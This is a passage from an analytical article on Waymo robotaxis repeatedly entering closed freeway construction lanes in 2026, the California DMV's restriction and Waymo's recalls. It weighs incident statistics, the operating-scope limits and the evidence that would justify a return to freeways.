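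California's restriction took effect on 11 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV applied it to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said that driverless freeway driving by Waymo posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), Groveman also said that the new incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents.

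The DMV has no authority outside California, but on 17 November news outlets reported that Waymo had stopped driving on freeways nationwide. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes and covered 4,488 cars with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole fleet. The interim remedy was again to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand, because cars did not always stay stopped when police signalled them to. Waymo had already fixed that problem with software.

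### When should Waymo have withdrawn?

In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving one day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In the autumn, it recorded eight incidents over 37 days and responded with an update. It began the nationwide pause only after the DMV had acted.

Waymo may have treated the two cases differently because seven entries in one day look like an emergency, while eight over five weeks could look like a low rate in a growing service. But in both cases, cars were still entering closed lanes after a recall meant to prevent it. A rule to withdraw after four incidents in any 30 days would have stopped freeway driving by 6 November, however the eight were spaced, before the three cars reached Burlingame. It isn't known whether Waymo had such a rule.

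The number of incidents is also hard to compare over time. The autumn count starts on 1 October, so it leaves out any incidents from the cars' first three months back on freeways. The recall covered more cars in November than in June and included a newer generation of the system. More incidents could reflect more driving, more roadworks or worse performance.

### Was a closed lane inside the scope?

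A car must not drive in a closed lane, just as it must not drive on a pavement. But any car that regularly drives on freeways will come across closed lanes, so the cars were within a freeway scope as they approached the cones. They handled the situation badly when they drove through them.

Waymo's explanation supports this reading. Waymo told NHTSA that the software failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Both are driving errors that could have occurred on permitted roads in permitted weather, with all five parameters in the running example well within their limits.

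The June recall documents don't quote the wording of Waymo's scope, so the scope may have excluded active construction zones. If so, the mistake was in failing to detect when a car was leaving the scope. That distinction would matter legally, but it would have made little difference to the workers, because a car that doesn't recognise a closure can't follow a rule to stay out of it.

Planned closures are an exception because a road authority knows about them beforehand, so a company can route its cars around them even if the cars can't recognise cones. All six events in Phoenix involved planned zones. Better use of the authorities' information might have prevented these events, if it accurately showed which ramps were closed and when. This information wouldn't help with a lane that police close after a crash.

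### Why city experience did not carry over

Waymo's cars had driven past roadworks in cities for years, with the same software and sensors. Three differences on freeways may explain why this wasn't enough, although no published test separates their effects.

A faster car has less time to interpret the cones. If they stand 15 metres apart, a car at 25 mph passes a gap every 1.3 seconds, and a car at 65 mph passes one every half second. A crash at 65 mph also involves nearly seven times as much energy as one at 25 mph.

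Freeway driving requires different priorities too. A car in the city can often deal with uncertainty by stopping. On a freeway, it should generally avoid stopping or braking hard, and it sometimes needs to change lanes quickly to get away from a hazard. Waymo described the priority given to other hazards as "inappropriately" high, which suggests that some cars treated a closed lane as the safer choice. Cars would seldom have faced that choice in city driving.

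This only partly fits Koopman's general argument that driverless cars have trouble detecting novel situations. His argument applies to a car that didn't recognise the construction zone. But if another car recognised the zone and entered it anyway to avoid another hazard, it needed a better rule for choosing between hazards, and a novelty detector might not have helped.

The third difference is that temporary rules can override the usual ones, though this also happens in the city. Hogan argues that driving is social as well as rule-based, since human drivers who have never seen a traffic break still tend to slow down and stay behind the police car. The recall over hand signals suggests that Waymo's cars had a similar weakness in the city. Some apparent failures to transfer city skills may therefore have occurred because the cars had not fully learned those skills in the city.

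### Why the remedy was a limit by road type

The expected number of times that cars enter a closed lane is

N = m × c × e

where m is the number of freeway miles driven, c is the number of closures a car encounters per mile, and e is the chance that it enters a closure it encounters. Each of Waymo's remedies reduced a different factor. Better recognition lowers e. Routing cars around planned construction lowers c, and so presumably did the November update to "reduce exposure". Keeping cars off freeways reduces m to zero.

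Suppose, using invented inputs, that the fleet drives 100,000 freeway miles a day, encounters a closure every 500 miles and enters one closure in 1,000. It would then enter 0.2 closures a day, or one every five days, roughly the rate of the reported incidents in October. If routing avoided nine closures out of ten, the fleet would enter one every 50 days. If recognition also became ten times better, it would enter one every 500 days.

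Gathering evidence that both improvements work takes time. A limit by road type needs almost no evidence, because the car can read the road type from its map, and the limit works for both planned and unplanned closures without relying on the recognition that has just failed. Freeways were already distinct enough from city streets to be a separate mode, so Waymo could withdraw freeway service and keep the rest. It had responded to the flooded roads in April in much the same way.

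Waymo could have kept more of its service by suspending freeway driving only at night, when road authorities schedule much of their work, or only near registered construction. However, under either limit its cars would still have encountered some closures, and after two rounds of partial fixes it would have been hard to persuade a regulator that a third was enough.

The broad limit also has drawbacks, because it excludes long stretches of open freeway where the cars may drive very well and moves trips onto streets with pedestrians and cross traffic. If a 15-mile freeway trip becomes an 18-mile trip on streets where crashes are twice as frequent per mile, the chance of a crash on that trip is 2.4 times as high. Judging the restriction by freeway incidents alone would miss this increase.

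Hogan also points out that a police officer may direct traffic off a street and onto a highway where the car isn't allowed to go. The car then has to disobey the officer, leave its scope or stop, and its developers should decide which before the restriction starts. The least bad choice might be to drive slowly to the next exit while remote staff watch, if the software still works on freeways.

### An imminent hazard or a good safety record?

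Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and that none of the closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury (Rivers). In a statement quoted by Wilkins, the company called the recalls "standard steps" in validating its technology as it moves into more complex environments. Hogan supports the pause but thinks the attempt to pass the police would probably not have ended badly, because Waymo's cars are good enough at avoiding obstacles.

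The overall crash record is meaningful evidence about the service as a whole, but it doesn't resolve the DMV's concern. It doesn't separate freeways from city streets, and it includes only crashes, while the DMV was responding to a danger that had not yet caused one.

The absence of injuries in the 11 autumn incidents is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the incidents were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an injury would be about 24% per incident. The true chance is probably far lower if the cars brake well for workers, but the incidents alone don't establish that. Three of them also happened at the same closure, so they provide less evidence than 11 separate cases would.

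The DMV's stronger argument is that the problem recurred. Waymo had investigated it, recalled its cars, changed the software and returned to freeways, and then its cars entered closed lanes again. There was therefore less reason than in June to trust the company's confidence in another fix. People working behind cones also have no practical way to protect themselves from a car that enters the closed lane. This evidence seems to justify the restriction, but it doesn't show that Waymo's freeway driving was more dangerous overall than human driving.

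To compare the two, a researcher would need the number of freeway miles behind the incident counts, but neither the recall reports from June nor the accounts of the one from November give it. Eight incidents in 20 million miles would be one-twentieth the rate of eight in one million. The number of closures the cars passed correctly would be even more useful. A car that enters 8 closures out of 100 can't reliably handle cones, but one that enters 8 out of 100,000 may do better than many human drivers. A fair comparison would also need a count of how often human drivers enter closed lanes without crashing, which often leaves no record.

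### What would justify a return

The DMV says its restriction will stay until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Without an agreed measure of effectiveness, the two could disagree for a long time about whether Waymo has done so.

A clean record in service would take a long time to show how far the incident rate had fallen. If incidents continued at the autumn rate of eight in 37 days, the chance of having none in 14 days would be about 5%. Two clean weeks with the same amount of driving would suggest that the rate had fallen, but not by how much. To show with the same confidence that it had fallen tenfold, Waymo would need about 139 clean days. It can't build that record with driverless cars on California's freeways during the restriction, and allowing them back just to build it would put the workers at risk again.

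In June, only nine days passed between the first updates and the return to freeways, so most of the evidence for that fix presumably came from elsewhere. Staged closures are a better source because they test e directly. If a car meets 3,000 varied closures on a test track and in a credible simulation without entering one, the 95% upper bound on e is about 1 in 1,000. The set should include closed ramps, gaps between cones, missing signs and a second hazard that could lead the car into the closed lane, since these resemble past failures. It should also include traffic breaks, which have no cones to recognise.

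The order covers the permits for deployment and driverless testing, so it appears to allow tests with a human driver. Waymo could then drive past real closures at night, with the driver ready to take over, and record how early the software recognises each one. Those drives would also test whether the simulated closures were realistic. If so, Waymo could propose returning in stages, with a limit on the number of cars and a rule for withdrawal that the DMV has seen in advance.
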